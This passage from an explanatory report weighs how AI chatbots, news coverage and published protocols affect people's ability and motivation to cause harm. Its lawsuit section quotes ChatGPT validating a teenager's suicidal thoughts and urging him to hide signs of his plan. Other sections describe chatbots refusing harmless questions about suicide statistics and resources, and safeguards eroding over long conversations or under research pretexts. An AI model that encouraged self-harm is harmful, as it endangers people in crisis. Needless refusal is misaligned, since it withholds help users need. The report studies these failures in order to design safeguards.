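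The Active Site trial probably understates how much AI helps people choose, because the researchers had already made the largest choice by setting the goals. Participants did have to choose materials. The group using mid-2025 AI models made its first requests sooner than the internet group but chose correctly about as often.

Research on uplift can draw attention to a danger. Zhang and colleagues, citing Bostrom, describe their own paper as a potential attention hazard because it shows that novices can now do work that once required experts. They left out operational detail but published the finding, reasoning that hiding it would leave governments and developers unprepared.

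### Novices or people with training

Researchers disagree about whose gain in ability matters most. Novices have the most room to improve, and there are far more of them than experts. Brent and McKelvey think models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons, which would make the number of motivated users the main concern.

People with some training are a concern because they can ask more precise questions and are better at recognising a wrong answer. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than complete novices, while specialists mainly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. Anthropic's testers saw the same pattern with Mythos 5.1. It gave optimistic plans but readily revised them when challenged, so users who knew how to challenge it caught more of the errors, while others carried them forward.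 Training also helps people notice the kind of near misses found in BenchBench-Cloning.

An exercise in the same system card suggests how much AI can help people working outside their specialty. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two teams had a specialist in plant disease and three had a general microbiologist. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Since every team had the model, the exercise does not show how large the gap would have been without it, though seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model.

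The Active Site trial provides little evidence on how previous experience in biology affects how much AI helps people. Experience made no clear difference to how much AI helped with growing cells, but that was the only task for which the researchers could examine this, and everyone in the trial was close to being a novice.

Part of the disagreement is about whether to measure the relative increase in a person's chance of success or the number of added successes. Suppose that 100 untrained people attempt something very hard, each with a 0.1% chance of success, and AI triples that chance. Expected successes rise from 0.1 to 0.3, an increase of 0.2. Suppose also that five trained people attempt it, each with a 20% chance, and AI raises that to 25%. Expected successes rise from 1 to 1.25, an increase of 0.25. The untrained group has a much larger relative uplift, but the trained group adds slightly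 more successes. With 200 untrained people, the untrained group would add more. Nobody knows the real numbers, and trained people might also attempt something more destructive.

Parry and colleagues' forecasters treated novices' laboratory skill as only part of the risk. When they imagined a future trial in which AI raised novices' success on the core tasks fivefold, from 5% to 25%, their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 roughly doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%.

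For work this hard, people with some training probably got the most meaningful help from the models of 2025 and early 2026, because users had to catch the models' mistakes. That advantage should shrink as the mistakes become rarer, since a novice who receives correct advice does not need to spot bad advice. The remaining difference between the two groups would then be mostly hands-on laboratory experience.

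## Whether a chatbot also moves people to act

Uplift trials do not settle whether a chatbot can make someone more willing to do harm. Research on imitation has the most evidence about how information affects that willingness, but it covers news stories and films, which have little in common with a chatbot's description of a method.

### What a private answer lacks

| Feature | News of a celebrity's suicide | A typical AI-generated description of a method |
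|---|---|---|
| **A real person** | Someone readers know and may admire | Nobody |
| **A completed act** | A death, along with other people's reactions to it | Steps only |
| **Publicity** | Front pages and broadcasts | None |
| **A shared audience** | Much of a country, within the same few days | One user |
| **Repetition** | Many reports over days or weeks | Only if the user keeps asking |

A chatbot's description lacks most of what researchers think makes examples contagious. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues proposed three ways that reports of a celebrity's suicide might lead to others: people identify with the celebrity, repeated coverage makes suicide seem normal, and the reports give information about the method. Only the third applies to the chatbot's description, and it mainly affects how a vulnerable person acts.

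The 13% rise in suicides after a celebrity's suicide also can't be used to estimate the effect of a single chatbot reply. It is a change in a whole population's count after a dated event, and private answers have no such date. The researchers also did not know how many of the people who died had seen the coverage. Suppose the coverage affected only those who saw it, and that they had been at the same risk as everyone else. Then it raised their risk by 13% if everyone saw it, 26% if half did, and 52% if a quarter did. So nobody knows how much a story affects a single reader.

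This argument shows only that estimates of contagion cannot be used to measure a chatbot's effect on motivation, which may not be zero. The table also describes a typical answer, but users can ask about a famous death, return to the subject every night for months, or post the conversation online for others to read.

Unlike a newspaper, a chatbot can also respond to what a user has just disclosed, perhaps in the middle of a crisis. Studies of news coverage cannot show whether this makes a reply more dangerous or more protective.

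### Encouragement without an example or a method

A chatbot can affect motivation by encouraging the user directly, with replies that support their wish to act or weaken whatever holds them back. Encouragement differs from imitation because nobody needs to have carried out the act before, and from instruction because the reply doesn't need to contain any usable steps.

The simplest kind is validation, in which the chatbot treats the wish as reasonable. A reply can also make the act seem normal, or claim that it is painless. Fear of pain restrains people, so a reassuring sentence in an otherwise technical answer could make the reader more willing to act as well as more able. A chatbot that advises someone to keep a plan secret may also prevent the people most likely to intervene from finding out.

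A chatbot can also prompt imitation in a private conversation by retelling publicised cases. This most closely resembles the cases studied in research on examples when a user asks the chatbot to play a past attacker. The user then has a real person and a completed act to imitate, and unlike a news report, the character can answer questions and offer approval. Bandura counted verbal descriptions as models, so his theory gives some reason to expect that such a character could weaken inhibitions. The character's words are invented, but that need not make them less effective.

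In the formula for expected events, encouragement would mainly raise the chance that someone who already intends to act will try. If that chance rose from 20% to 25%, expected events would rise by a quarter, whether the act was easy or hard. Instructions, by contrast, add very little when nearly anyone can carry out the act. Encouragement is therefore a particular concern for suicide, where lack of skill often isn't what holds a person back.

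None of Bostrom's categories of information hazard fits encouragement exactly. Urging that conveys no information falls outside his definition, but much encouragement contains some true information, and several of his categories come close to covering that kind.

Validation probably fits best under what he calls a biasing hazard, in which information triggers or amplifies a person's biases and leads them further from the truth. One of his examples is a conceited person who does well in a trivia quiz. In a footnote he adds that people who underestimate themselves tend to accept feedback that confirms their low opinion and ignore feedback that contradicts it. A despairing user might respond to a chatbot's agreement in the same way, even if the chatbot made only the true statement that many people feel like this.

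Bostrom illustrates temptation hazard with a recovering alcoholic who reads a vivid account of a fine wine. A long discussion of suicide, even an accurate one, might similarly harm someone who is trying to put it out of their mind. Role model hazard fits the attacker whom others imitate. It may also fit a chatbot that someone talks to all day, because Bostrom applies it to the company people keep as well as to famous cases. A false assurance that an act is painless fits none of these categories, since his definition of information hazards covers only true information.

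### What families allege and what OpenAI answers

Example, instruction and encouragement all appear in the case of a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive that August in *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025). They allege that their son began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and that within months, over thousands of chats, it became his closest confidant. They say it validated his suicidal thoughts, drew him away from his family and, from January 2025, gave him technical information about methods. They blame features of the model he used, GPT-4o, including its memory for personal details, human-like manner and tendency to affirm whatever a user felt.

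The Raines' lawyers also quote from the chats. These quotations are stronger evidence than the lawyers' descriptions, although the lawyers selected them. In one, ChatGPT told the boy that his brother had met only the version of him that he let people see, while ChatGPT had seen everything. In another, he wrote that he wanted someone to find a sign of his plan and stop him, and ChatGPT asked him not to leave the sign in view. When he worried that his parents would blame themselves, ChatGPT's reply treated this as no reason to stay alive. All three replies could affect motivation without teaching him how to do anything.

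Elsewhere, the two routes combine. The boy asked about the method a celebrity had used, and his parents allege that ChatGPT explained what made it lethal. If so, the chatbot added instruction to an example set by a publicised death.

The lawyers' description is sometimes harsher than the passage they quote. In December 2024, the boy wrote that he never acted on his intrusive thoughts but found it calming to know that suicide was possible. His parents allege that ChatGPT then pulled him deeper into hopelessness. In the quoted reply, ChatGPT acknowledged that this was hard to share and told him there was no shame in it. It added that many people with anxiety find comfort in imagining a way out, because it can feel like regaining control. Some readers will see this as ordinary reassurance, while others will think it made suicidal thoughts seem normal. The quoted part does not suggest that he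 talk to anyone.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court in November 2025 that the chatbot had directed the boy to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had told the chatbot that his risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, went back several years before he first used it.

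The two accounts are partly compatible. The Raines accept that ChatGPT sometimes gave their son crisis resources, but call these perfunctory. A long chat history can contain both a hundred referrals and several replies that undermine them, and counting the referrals does not show which replies influenced him.

The Raines also accuse OpenAI of choosing not to block conversations about self-harm even though it blocks requests for copyrighted material. On the day they sued, the company published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, including how it blocks content (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025).

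Other families and users have since made similar claims. The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026) covers a suit that a Canadian mother filed in a US court in June 2026. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a man with bipolar disorder who alleges the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking before he attempted suicide. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs in such cases, announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

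Eight state attorneys general have also sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes their complaints, which they all filed on the same day in October and which accuse the company of various illegal activities. The states coordinated their suits, share the same lawyers and use large identical passages, so the complaints are not eight independent accounts. They are also accusations rather than official findings.

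KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that it is still undecided in the San Francisco cases whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible for such deaths. Even a ruling for the families would not show how often chatbots contribute to them. So many people use ChatGPT that some of those who die by suicide will have confided in it, whether or not it influenced them. Lawyers also look for the most troubling conversations and have no reason to publish those that left a user feeling better. The suits by families and users described here concern harm to the users themselves, so they provide little evidence on whether a chatbot can move someone to attack other people.

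### Why people who ask are more likely to act

People who ask about methods may already intend to act. If so, they will be more likely than other users to harm themselves or others, even if the chatbot's answers have no effect.

An invented example shows how strong this selection effect can be. Of 10,000 chatbot users, 100 already intend to act, and 40 of those ask about methods. So do 99 of the other 9,900 users, perhaps out of curiosity or to research a novel. One in ten of those who intend to act will make an attempt whatever the chatbot tells them, and nobody else will.

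| | Users | Users who already intend to act | Attempts | Share who attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Asked about methods** | 139 | 40 | 4 | 2.9% |
| **Did not ask** | 9,861 | 60 | 6 | 0.06% |

People who asked the chatbot are about 47 times as likely to make an attempt as those who didn't, even though its answers changed nothing. Researchers who compared the two groups without knowing who already intended to act could easily blame the chatbot.

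The amount of use is misleading for a similar reason. A person whose condition is getting worse may talk to a chatbot more, so a rise in use before a death could be a symptom of the crisis rather than its cause.

In the Raine case, both sides say the boy had suicidal thoughts before any discussion of methods. His parents say he mentioned these thoughts by late 2024 and that ChatGPT discussed methods with him from January 2025, so the instructions are unlikely to have created the wish. But O'Connor and Kirtley's model separates having suicidal thoughts from acting on them, and many people who have such thoughts never make an attempt. OpenAI's evidence about earlier years is relevant to where the thoughts came from, but it doesn't settle whether the chatbot's replies made him more ready to act on them.

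A better test would compare people who asked similar questions but received different answers. When a company changes how its model responds, the change reaches all its users at once, much as the 1991 book gave many readers the same advice at about the same time. Researchers could compare attempts among people who raise the subject before and after the update. They would need access to private chats and medical records, and would have to allow for users who move to another chatbot when the first one refuses. Even without that evidence, the possibility that the people who ask are the ones closest to acting is no reason to dismiss the danger, because a reply could matter most to them.

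### Changing an opinion and changing what someone does

Experiments on persuasion avoid the selection problem by randomly assigning people to conversations. They show that AI models can be very persuasive, at least about politics and charity.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers. Participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points compared with a chat on a non-political topic, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them did not clearly make the debaters more persuasive.

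The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can provide. It made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. False claims seemed to persuade about as well as true ones, and participants could rarely tell them apart. So if a chatbot wrongly describes an act as easy or painless, its users may not notice the mistake.

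Persuasion can also change what people do. When participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to a children's charity, a conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, while one with a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence.

These conversations were openly persuasive, but most people do not open a chatbot to hear arguments for a policy. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single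 open conversation moved it by 21.

They conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an argument. Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no evidence of AI persuasion in the real world, although every political campaign can use the technology.

This is less reassuring for self-harm than for politics. People in the covert experiment may seldom have mentioned the policy, whereas someone in despair may talk about it every day. The covert chatbot also argued against what its users believed, while the families suing OpenAI mostly describe a chatbot that agreed with what the user already felt. And a few deaths among a very large number of users would not show up in the election results or opinion polls that people use to look for political persuasion.

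There are also good reasons not to treat changes of opinion as evidence about violence or suicide. Agreeing with a different policy is easy, but both of these acts go against strong inhibitions and usually against what the person's friends and family want. The models in these experiments were also following instructions to persuade. Finally, opinion and behaviour can respond to different things, even when the behaviour is easy.

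Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured AI's effect on both opinions and actions. In two experiments with 14,779 people, a short conversation with AI made participants 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. Yet the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05. Telling the AI to supply information about the issue worked well for changing opinions but was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by about 16 percentage points.

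In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told AI models to argue for conspiracy theories that their American participants were unsure about. Belief in the theories rose, but the conversations had little effect on the mock social media posts participants wrote afterward. Belief rose much less when the researchers told the model to use only accurate information, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote the theories. Developers likewise have at least some control over whether a chatbot encourages its users.

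A more worrying result from the petition experiments is that opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose mostly among people who already did. If harmful acts follow the same pattern, a chatbot would be more dangerous when talking to someone already inclined to act than to someone it had to convince, and a study of average opinion would miss most of the danger. But signing a petition takes a minute, and planning an attack takes far more effort. Even clicking a screen up to 100 times to raise money, which Hackenburg and colleagues also asked participants to do, is trivial by comparison. The AI conversation added only 2.3 clicks, and that result was no longer statistically significant when one of the eight petitions was excluded.

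Persuasion has to last longer to produce some acts than others. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the debating and canvassing experiments again after five to ten months and found that the AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. An attack that takes months to prepare would probably require continued encouragement. A suicidal crisis is usually short, so an effect that lasts a few hours could be enough to lead to an attempt, and a few hours of good support could be enough to prevent one.

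### When the news about a chatbot becomes the example

A private answer can lead to a public example if the user acts on it and journalists report the case. Suppose someone plans an attack with a chatbot's help, and the attack becomes national news. The coverage has every feature in the first table that the chatbot's answer lacked, including an identifiable person and an audience that hears the same story for days.

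The chatbot's part in the story may matter even if its help was trivial. A headline about an attack planned with AI suggests that people without skill or accomplices can now carry one out, which could make readers feel more capable of doing so themselves. The headline is also an attention hazard because readers learn that they can ask a chatbot, and they may then obtain instructions that the news reports left out.

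Coverage of lawsuits can have a similar effect. The Raines' complaint, a public document, describes methods as well as a teenager's last months because his parents have to show what the chatbot told him. A journalist who repeats those passages gives readers both a person to identify with and information about a method. The WHO's advice to leave methods out of stories about suicide applies even when the method is part of the evidence against a company.

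The harm from such coverage can only be inferred. The inference is fairly strong for suicide, because suicides rise after news of celebrity suicides, although most people in these lawsuits were unknown before the coverage. It is weaker for attacks, because researchers disagree about whether mass violence is contagious. In both cases, the harm would depend on how journalists tell the story and how many people follow it. An attacker who got nothing useful from a chatbot could therefore inspire more imitators than someone whom a chatbot helped a great deal but whose case received little attention.

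## Judging four cases and choosing a safeguard

An editor, a journal reviewer or an AI developer has to judge a text before knowing what its readers will do with it. They can still work out which part of the formula for expected events the text would change, and choose a safeguard that acts on that part. If the text contains instructions, their effect depends largely on how far they go beyond what readers already have.

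### What a piece of information adds

Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, suggest how to judge this. They wrote for biologists, but their tests suit most instructions:

- Does the information make people significantly more capable of harm than widely available sources already do?
- Does it supply the hardest missing piece? Many harmful projects need several pieces of information, and one piece is less dangerous while many others are still unknown. The hardest piece may be tacit knowledge.
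- Can it replace something else that people lack, such as money, equipment or a sample of an organism?
- Who could use it, for good purposes as well as bad?

The same finding can be dangerous if a hostile state learns it but harmless if a lone terrorist does, because the terrorist has no way to apply it. Potential misusers also differ in what they could discover for themselves. Suppose three expert groups and 100 amateurs want to misuse an insight, and each expert group has a 90% chance of reaching it unaided, while each amateur has a 5% chance. On average, publication gives the insight to 0.3 expert groups and 95 amateurs who would not have found it themselves. Lewis and colleagues therefore think it is fairly safe to share an easily rediscovered insight if the only likely misusers are a few sophisticated groups, but risky if there are many unsophisticated ones.

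The answers can change as techniques become cheaper, so a reviewer has to think some years ahead. When the degree of danger is unclear, they recommend caution, because underestimating a hazard usually does more harm than overestimating it. Applied strictly, that rule would delay much ordinary biology, since even research on how a common drug works might help someone make a pathogen resistant to it.

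### Publicity that gave enemies ideas

Information can also lead a hostile group to want a weapon it had not considered. Lewis and colleagues give two examples. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan concluded that those powers thought the weapons were useful, so it started its own programme and used them in the Second World War. Decades later, American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to begin a biological weapons programme.

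Both warnings were attention hazards in Bostrom's sense. They taught no technique, but in the formula they raised the number of people who intended to act. There is little evidence for either example. The al-Qaeda one relies on a 2002 magazine article, and nobody can tell whether either programme would have started anyway. Still, the examples show that a paper can tell readers which weapon experts fear even after a reviewer has removed every technical detail.

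### A front-page story about a celebrity's suicide

A story like this is an example, and it is also partly an instruction if it describes the method. It probably mainly affects people who already have suicidal thoughts, making some of them more ready to act. In the invented figures below, 1,000 people in a region intend to die by suicide.

| Version of the story | Chance that each person makes an attempt | Chance that an attempt is fatal | Expected deaths |
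|---|---|---|---|
| **No story** | 10% | 10% | 10 |
| **Front page, with the method** | 11% | 10.3% | 11.33 |
| **Front page, without the method** | 11% | 10% | 11 |
| **Inside page, without the method** | 10.4% | 10% | 10.4 |

In this example, the full front-page version increases deaths by 13%, a figure chosen to match the average rise after celebrities' deaths. Leaving out the method prevents only a quarter of the additional deaths, and moving the story to an inside page prevents a further 45%, though the real split is unknown. The verdict that such stories lead to deaths is the best supported of the four. The World Health Organization adds that the stories don't just hasten deaths that would have happened slightly later, because no matching fall follows the rise.

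The WHO advises newspapers to put a story on an inside page and broadcasters not to lead with it, so that it is less prominent. It also advises against live blogs, open comment sections and repeated coverage. If editors mention the method at all, they should do so once, in general terms, in the middle of the story. The *Media Guidelines for Reporting Suicide* (2026) from the British charity Samaritans also urge care with push notifications, which can put even an inside-page story in front of everyone who receives them.

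Guidelines for reporting suicide appear to have worked better on the part of a story that informs readers about the method than on the parts that present an example. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* pools 15 studies from 11 countries. After guidelines appeared, stories were 1.33 times as likely to leave out the method, so if 60% omitted it before, about 80% would do so afterwards. Prominence did not measurably improve (a ratio of 0.98), and neither did the use of photographs and recordings (0.99). The prominence result comes from only six studies, whose results vary widely.

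It is less clear whether guidelines save lives. The pooled ratio for suicides is 0.97, or a 3% fall, with a range from a 16% fall to an 11% rise. The most striking result comes from Vienna, where experts issued guidelines in 1987 on reporting one type of suicide. According to the WHO, suicides of that type fell by 75% and the city's overall rate fell by 20%. Suicides and attempts of that type dropped suddenly, from 19 in the first half of 1987 to three in the second half. But these numbers are small and had been rising since 1984, so part of the fall may have been a return to normal. *Strategies for Reducing Suicide …*, a later review, accepts that the fall was large but concludes that the evaluation cannot confirm its cause.

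*The Werther effect following the suicides of three Korean celebrities (2017–2018)* reports that suicides in South Korea rose after the three deaths, but by less than in studies that predate the country's third set of reporting guidelines. The guidelines may not be the reason for the smaller rise, because different celebrities attract different audiences. Much of the content on web portals, video platforms and social networks ignored the guidelines. A university suicide-prevention centre in Hong Kong has since extended its own recommendations to social media, according to RTHK's *Suicide reporting guidelines expanded for social media* (2026).

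Editors can also publish stories about people who overcome suicidal thoughts. Researchers call the protective effect of such stories the Papageno effect, after the character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who plans to take his life but changes his mind when others remind him of alternatives. The evidence includes randomised trials, which are hard to run on front-page news. In one, *Effects of suicide prevention videos developed by and targeting adolescents*, young people watched a short film in which an adolescent described getting help and recovering. They reported fewer suicidal thoughts afterwards and were still more inclined to seek help four weeks later. *Media Exposure of Suicidal Behaviour*, a review of reviews, also finds protection lasting up to a month in vulnerable groups.

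Most of these trials measured thoughts and intentions, and the average effect was small. The WHO also describes a study that measured deaths after an American hip-hop song used a helpline's phone number as its title. Over the 34 days when the song received the most attention, the helpline took over 9,000 more calls than expected, and there were 245 fewer suicides, a fall of 5.5%. But this is only one song, and something else could have lowered suicides in those weeks. Samaritans also warns that a recovery story can backfire if it names a method or a place.

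### A scientific protocol with a dangerous use

A journal receives a paper with a protocol that could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. The protocol is data, with nobody in it to imitate, and it mainly affects ability. Suppose 20 groups worldwide want such a weapon, each has a 10% chance of trying, and each attempt has a 1% chance of success. The expected number of successes is 0.02. If the protocol supplies the hardest missing piece and raises the chance of success to 4%, the expected number rises to 0.08. If the journal withholds that piece, the chance of success might rise only to 1.5%, and the expected number to 0.03.

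These figures leave out how bad an event would be, which Lewis and colleagues weigh heavily. In 2001, Australian researchers reported that a modified mousepox virus had killed vaccinated mice. In the worst case, someone would apply the finding to a related human virus, which could threaten civilisation. Defenders of the paper said it alerted other laboratories to the danger and prompted work on new drugs. Lewis and colleagues think such benefits may need to be greater to justify publication when the worst case is a catastrophe and the paper supplies much of the knowledge needed to cause it.

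Secrecy can also be a mistake. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that they said existing antitoxins could not neutralise. With the journal's agreement, they withheld its genetic sequence, which limited how many laboratories could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that an existing antitoxin worked. More openness might have let them discover sooner that the danger was smaller than it looked.

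Publication can reduce expected harm even if it makes an attack more likely. Suppose it raises the expected number of attacks from 0.02 to 0.03 but leads to a treatment that halves the deaths in each one. Expected deaths then fall by a quarter, because 0.03 × 0.5 is 0.015, compared with 0.02 before.

A third dispute shows why timing matters. In September 2011, the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his team had made a bird flu virus contagious in a laboratory mammal. A US government advisory board later recommended against publishing the work. By then the conference audience had heard the main result, and the argument over the details made it famous. Publication helped people watching for a natural pandemic, who needed to know which mutations to look for. Lewis and colleagues would rather have scientists and funders anticipate such findings and decide how to handle them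 before the experiments begin.

A journal can publish a paper but withhold the hardest step, or give that step only to researchers whose identity and purpose it has checked. Authors can avoid pointing out how someone might misuse a result. These measures work best if what is left out is hard to rediscover, and they may weaken as science becomes more accessible. An AI developer who wants similar protection has to consider troubleshooting as well as protocols, because a model that refuses to write a protocol but corrects a user's failed attempt may have supplied the harder part.

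Controlling materials can lower the chance of success even after the instructions have spread. This safeguard is weaker where information can replace the material, since a laboratory can sometimes make an organism from its published sequence without a sample.

Any verdict on a single protocol is very uncertain. Lewis and colleagues describe no attack that followed from these three studies, so the cases show how experts reasoned, not how much harm publication did. The trials of AI assistance show that people can gain ability from instructions, but the participants had a laboratory and did not intend to harm anyone.

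### A chatbot's answer about methods to a person in distress

A chatbot that describes a suicide method is giving instructions, but the user is in distress, so the rest of the reply matters at least as much. To compare four possible replies using invented figures, suppose 1,000 people who intend to die by suicide ask a chatbot about methods.

| Reply | Chance that each person makes an attempt | Chance that an attempt is fatal | Expected deaths |
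|---|---|---|---|
| **Steps, in a neutral tone** | 10% | 15% | 15 |
| **Steps, with reassurance about pain** | 12% | 15% | 18 |
| **A refusal and nothing else** | 10% | 10% | 10 |
| **A refusal, then support that leads to help** | 8% | 10% | 8 |

The figures in the table apply only if people cannot find the steps elsewhere. If half of those who make an attempt find equally good instructions through a search engine, the average chance of death rises to 12.5% after either kind of refusal. The bare refusal then leads to 12.5 deaths and the supportive one to 10. Withholding the steps now prevents 2.5 deaths instead of 5, while the support prevents 2.5 instead of 2. Support therefore matters more when people can easily find a method elsewhere.

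No one has measured these rates. Researchers have mostly tested how chatbots respond, and know much less about what happens to users afterwards. The case for withholding methods is still fairly strong, because the possible harm is death and a user in a crisis gains little from the answer. How much a supportive reply helps is much less certain.

In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, written for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) compared the companies' published policies. The policies agree on crisis resources but differ on what else a chatbot should offer.

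| Company | Published approach in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | A classifier triggers a banner with crisis resources, and audits check whether the model agrees with hopeless thoughts |
| **Google** | The model redirects high-risk requests to crisis resources without continuing the conversation |
| **Meta** | Developers who use its models can choose to switch on filters |
| **OpenAI** | The model responds with empathy, may suggest calming exercises and directs users to professional care |
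| **xAI** | The rules forbid promoting self-harm, and the model shares crisis resources, reportedly inconsistently |
| **DeepSeek** | No published policy on self-harm |

OpenAI has since said, in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, that it trains the model to refuse requests for instructions on suicide or self-harm, redirect the conversation, and show local crisis services. Users can also choose a trusted person for the system to alert. For teenagers, OpenAI promises stronger guardrails and encouragement to find support offline. Anthropic says Claude's banner leads to helplines in more than 170 countries. Its *Crisis helpline support in Claude* also describes a short digital safety plan that users can make for difficult moments.

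A safety plan can work on both motivation and ability. Clinicians use one to list a person's warning signs, ways of coping and people to call, and to make any means of suicide harder to reach. This matches wider advice from the World Health Organization (WHO), whose four recommended measures include limiting access to means and identifying people at risk early (UN News, *‘Shift the narrative’ on suicide to prevent loss of 720,000 lives annually*, 2025). The International Association for Suicide Prevention (IASP, 2026) reports that a WHO official told an event in Geneva that all four now have a digital side. For a chatbot, withholding a method resembles limiting access to means, and noticing distress resembles early identification.

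Noticing distress is harder than refusing a question. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a 2025 RAND study in which Gemini would not say how many people die by suicide in the United States each year, and ChatGPT declined to name good online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. Yet ChatGPT and Claude directly answered some questions about how lethal different methods were. So the chatbots sometimes withheld harmless or useful information and gave out information that a person in crisis could use to harm themselves. Companies have since replaced those models, so the results may no longer hold.

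Samaritans warns that a chatbot's safeguards can weaken during a long conversation until it reveals information about methods. Warning signs may also be spread over many messages that each look harmless alone. A user's stated reason is also unreliable, because some people in a crisis say they are asking for research. Common Sense Media, a children's safety nonprofit, found that Claude gave good crisis resources but often misjudged when to inform, listen or refer someone elsewhere. The nonprofit recommends that teenagers not use Claude for emotional support.

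The best response to a warning sign also depends on how often the sign is wrong. Suppose 1,000 of every million conversations involve someone at serious risk, and a classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags 900 people at risk and 9,990 who are not, so only about one flag in 12 is right. A helpline banner does very little harm to the other 11, but a police visit could frighten or endanger them. This supports gentle responses to most flags and more intrusive ones only when the evidence is much stronger. Anthropic accepts many false alarms on purpose, since it also shows the banner to people who ask on behalf of someone else or are writing fiction about suicide.

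### A news report on an attack planned with AI

The journalist's report is an example because it describes an attacker and a completed act. It may also contain instructions if the journalist quotes what the chatbot wrote. Suppose 100 people who might see the report intend a similar attack, each has a 1% chance of trying, and each attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.1.

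A dramatic report that makes the attacker famous might raise the number of people who intend to act from 100 to 110. If it also gives the impression that AI makes such attacks easy, the chance that each of them tries might rise to 1.2%, and expected attacks to 0.132. If it also quotes usable advice from the chatbot, the chance of success could rise to 15%, and expected attacks to 0.198. A restrained report that leaves all this out might add only two people to the original 100, bringing expected attacks to 0.102.

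The evidence is much thinner than for celebrity suicides. The WHO says there is some evidence that sensational reports of mass killings lead others to imitate them, but that researchers have studied this less than suicide. Researchers also disagree about whether mass violence is contagious at all, as Mohiyeddini's review shows. No research covers AI's part in the story, so the claim that the headline affects readers' confidence is a guess based on theories of perceived control.

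Even so, most of the precautions are easy to take. The WHO passes on recommendations to give attackers less attention, because readers may identify with the attackers. It also warns against using an attacker's suicidal thoughts to explain an attack, since such thoughts are common and such attacks are extremely rare. A journalist can report that a chatbot helped and that its safeguards failed, but leave out the questions that got past them. The journalist can give the exact wording to the company and the authorities, who can use it to fix the fault. This follows the principle of Lewis and colleagues that disclosure should help defenders more than attackers.

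If the plot failed because the chatbot's advice was wrong, saying so in general terms could make AI look less useful to the next attacker, but explaining which step was wrong would correct the mistake for them.

### Signs of the wrong safeguard

A safeguard can work as intended and still leave most of the harm in place. Suppose someone has already decided to carry out an attack and has a manual that gives them a 30% chance of success. Keeping attackers off newspaper front pages leaves the expected number of successful attacks by this person at 0.3, while controls on materials that cut the chance of success to 5% reduce it to 0.05. When a method stays common long after news coverage has faded, the problem probably lies in the instructions or the materials, and calmer reporting will do little to reduce it.

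The reverse can happen when a newspaper removes every suicide method from its stories but keeps the photographs and front-page placement. If suicides by several methods still rise after a celebrity's death, the example is probably still influencing readers.

Suppressing a document loudly can increase the number of people who want it. In the protocol example, withholding the hardest piece kept expected events at 0.03, compared with 0.08 under full publication. If a public dispute over the decision doubles the number of interested groups from 20 to 40, the figure rises to 0.06, which removes three fifths of the benefit of withholding. Lewis and colleagues point out that such disputes may also reward scientists who want notoriety. A jump in searches for a document after an attempt to remove it is a clear warning of this effect. Deciding early and quietly avoids most of this, but makes the decision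 harder for outsiders to check.

A bare refusal fails the user, but a company that counts only refusals will record it as a success. The signs of failure come afterwards, if the user leaves at once, rephrases the question or returns in a worse state. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off a conversation can itself be harmful, since it may abandon someone in a crisis, and that showing a telephone number is not the same as connecting a person to help. Some people avoid helplines because they fear the police or an involuntary stay in hospital. In one test, an open model became less likely to invite further conversation as users gave more signs of risk, which is the opposite of good clinical practice.

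A chatbot can also err by being warm without being useful. Skilled clinicians accept a patient's pain but gently question the belief that things are hopeless, whereas a chatbot may simply agree with that belief.

### What the safeguards cost

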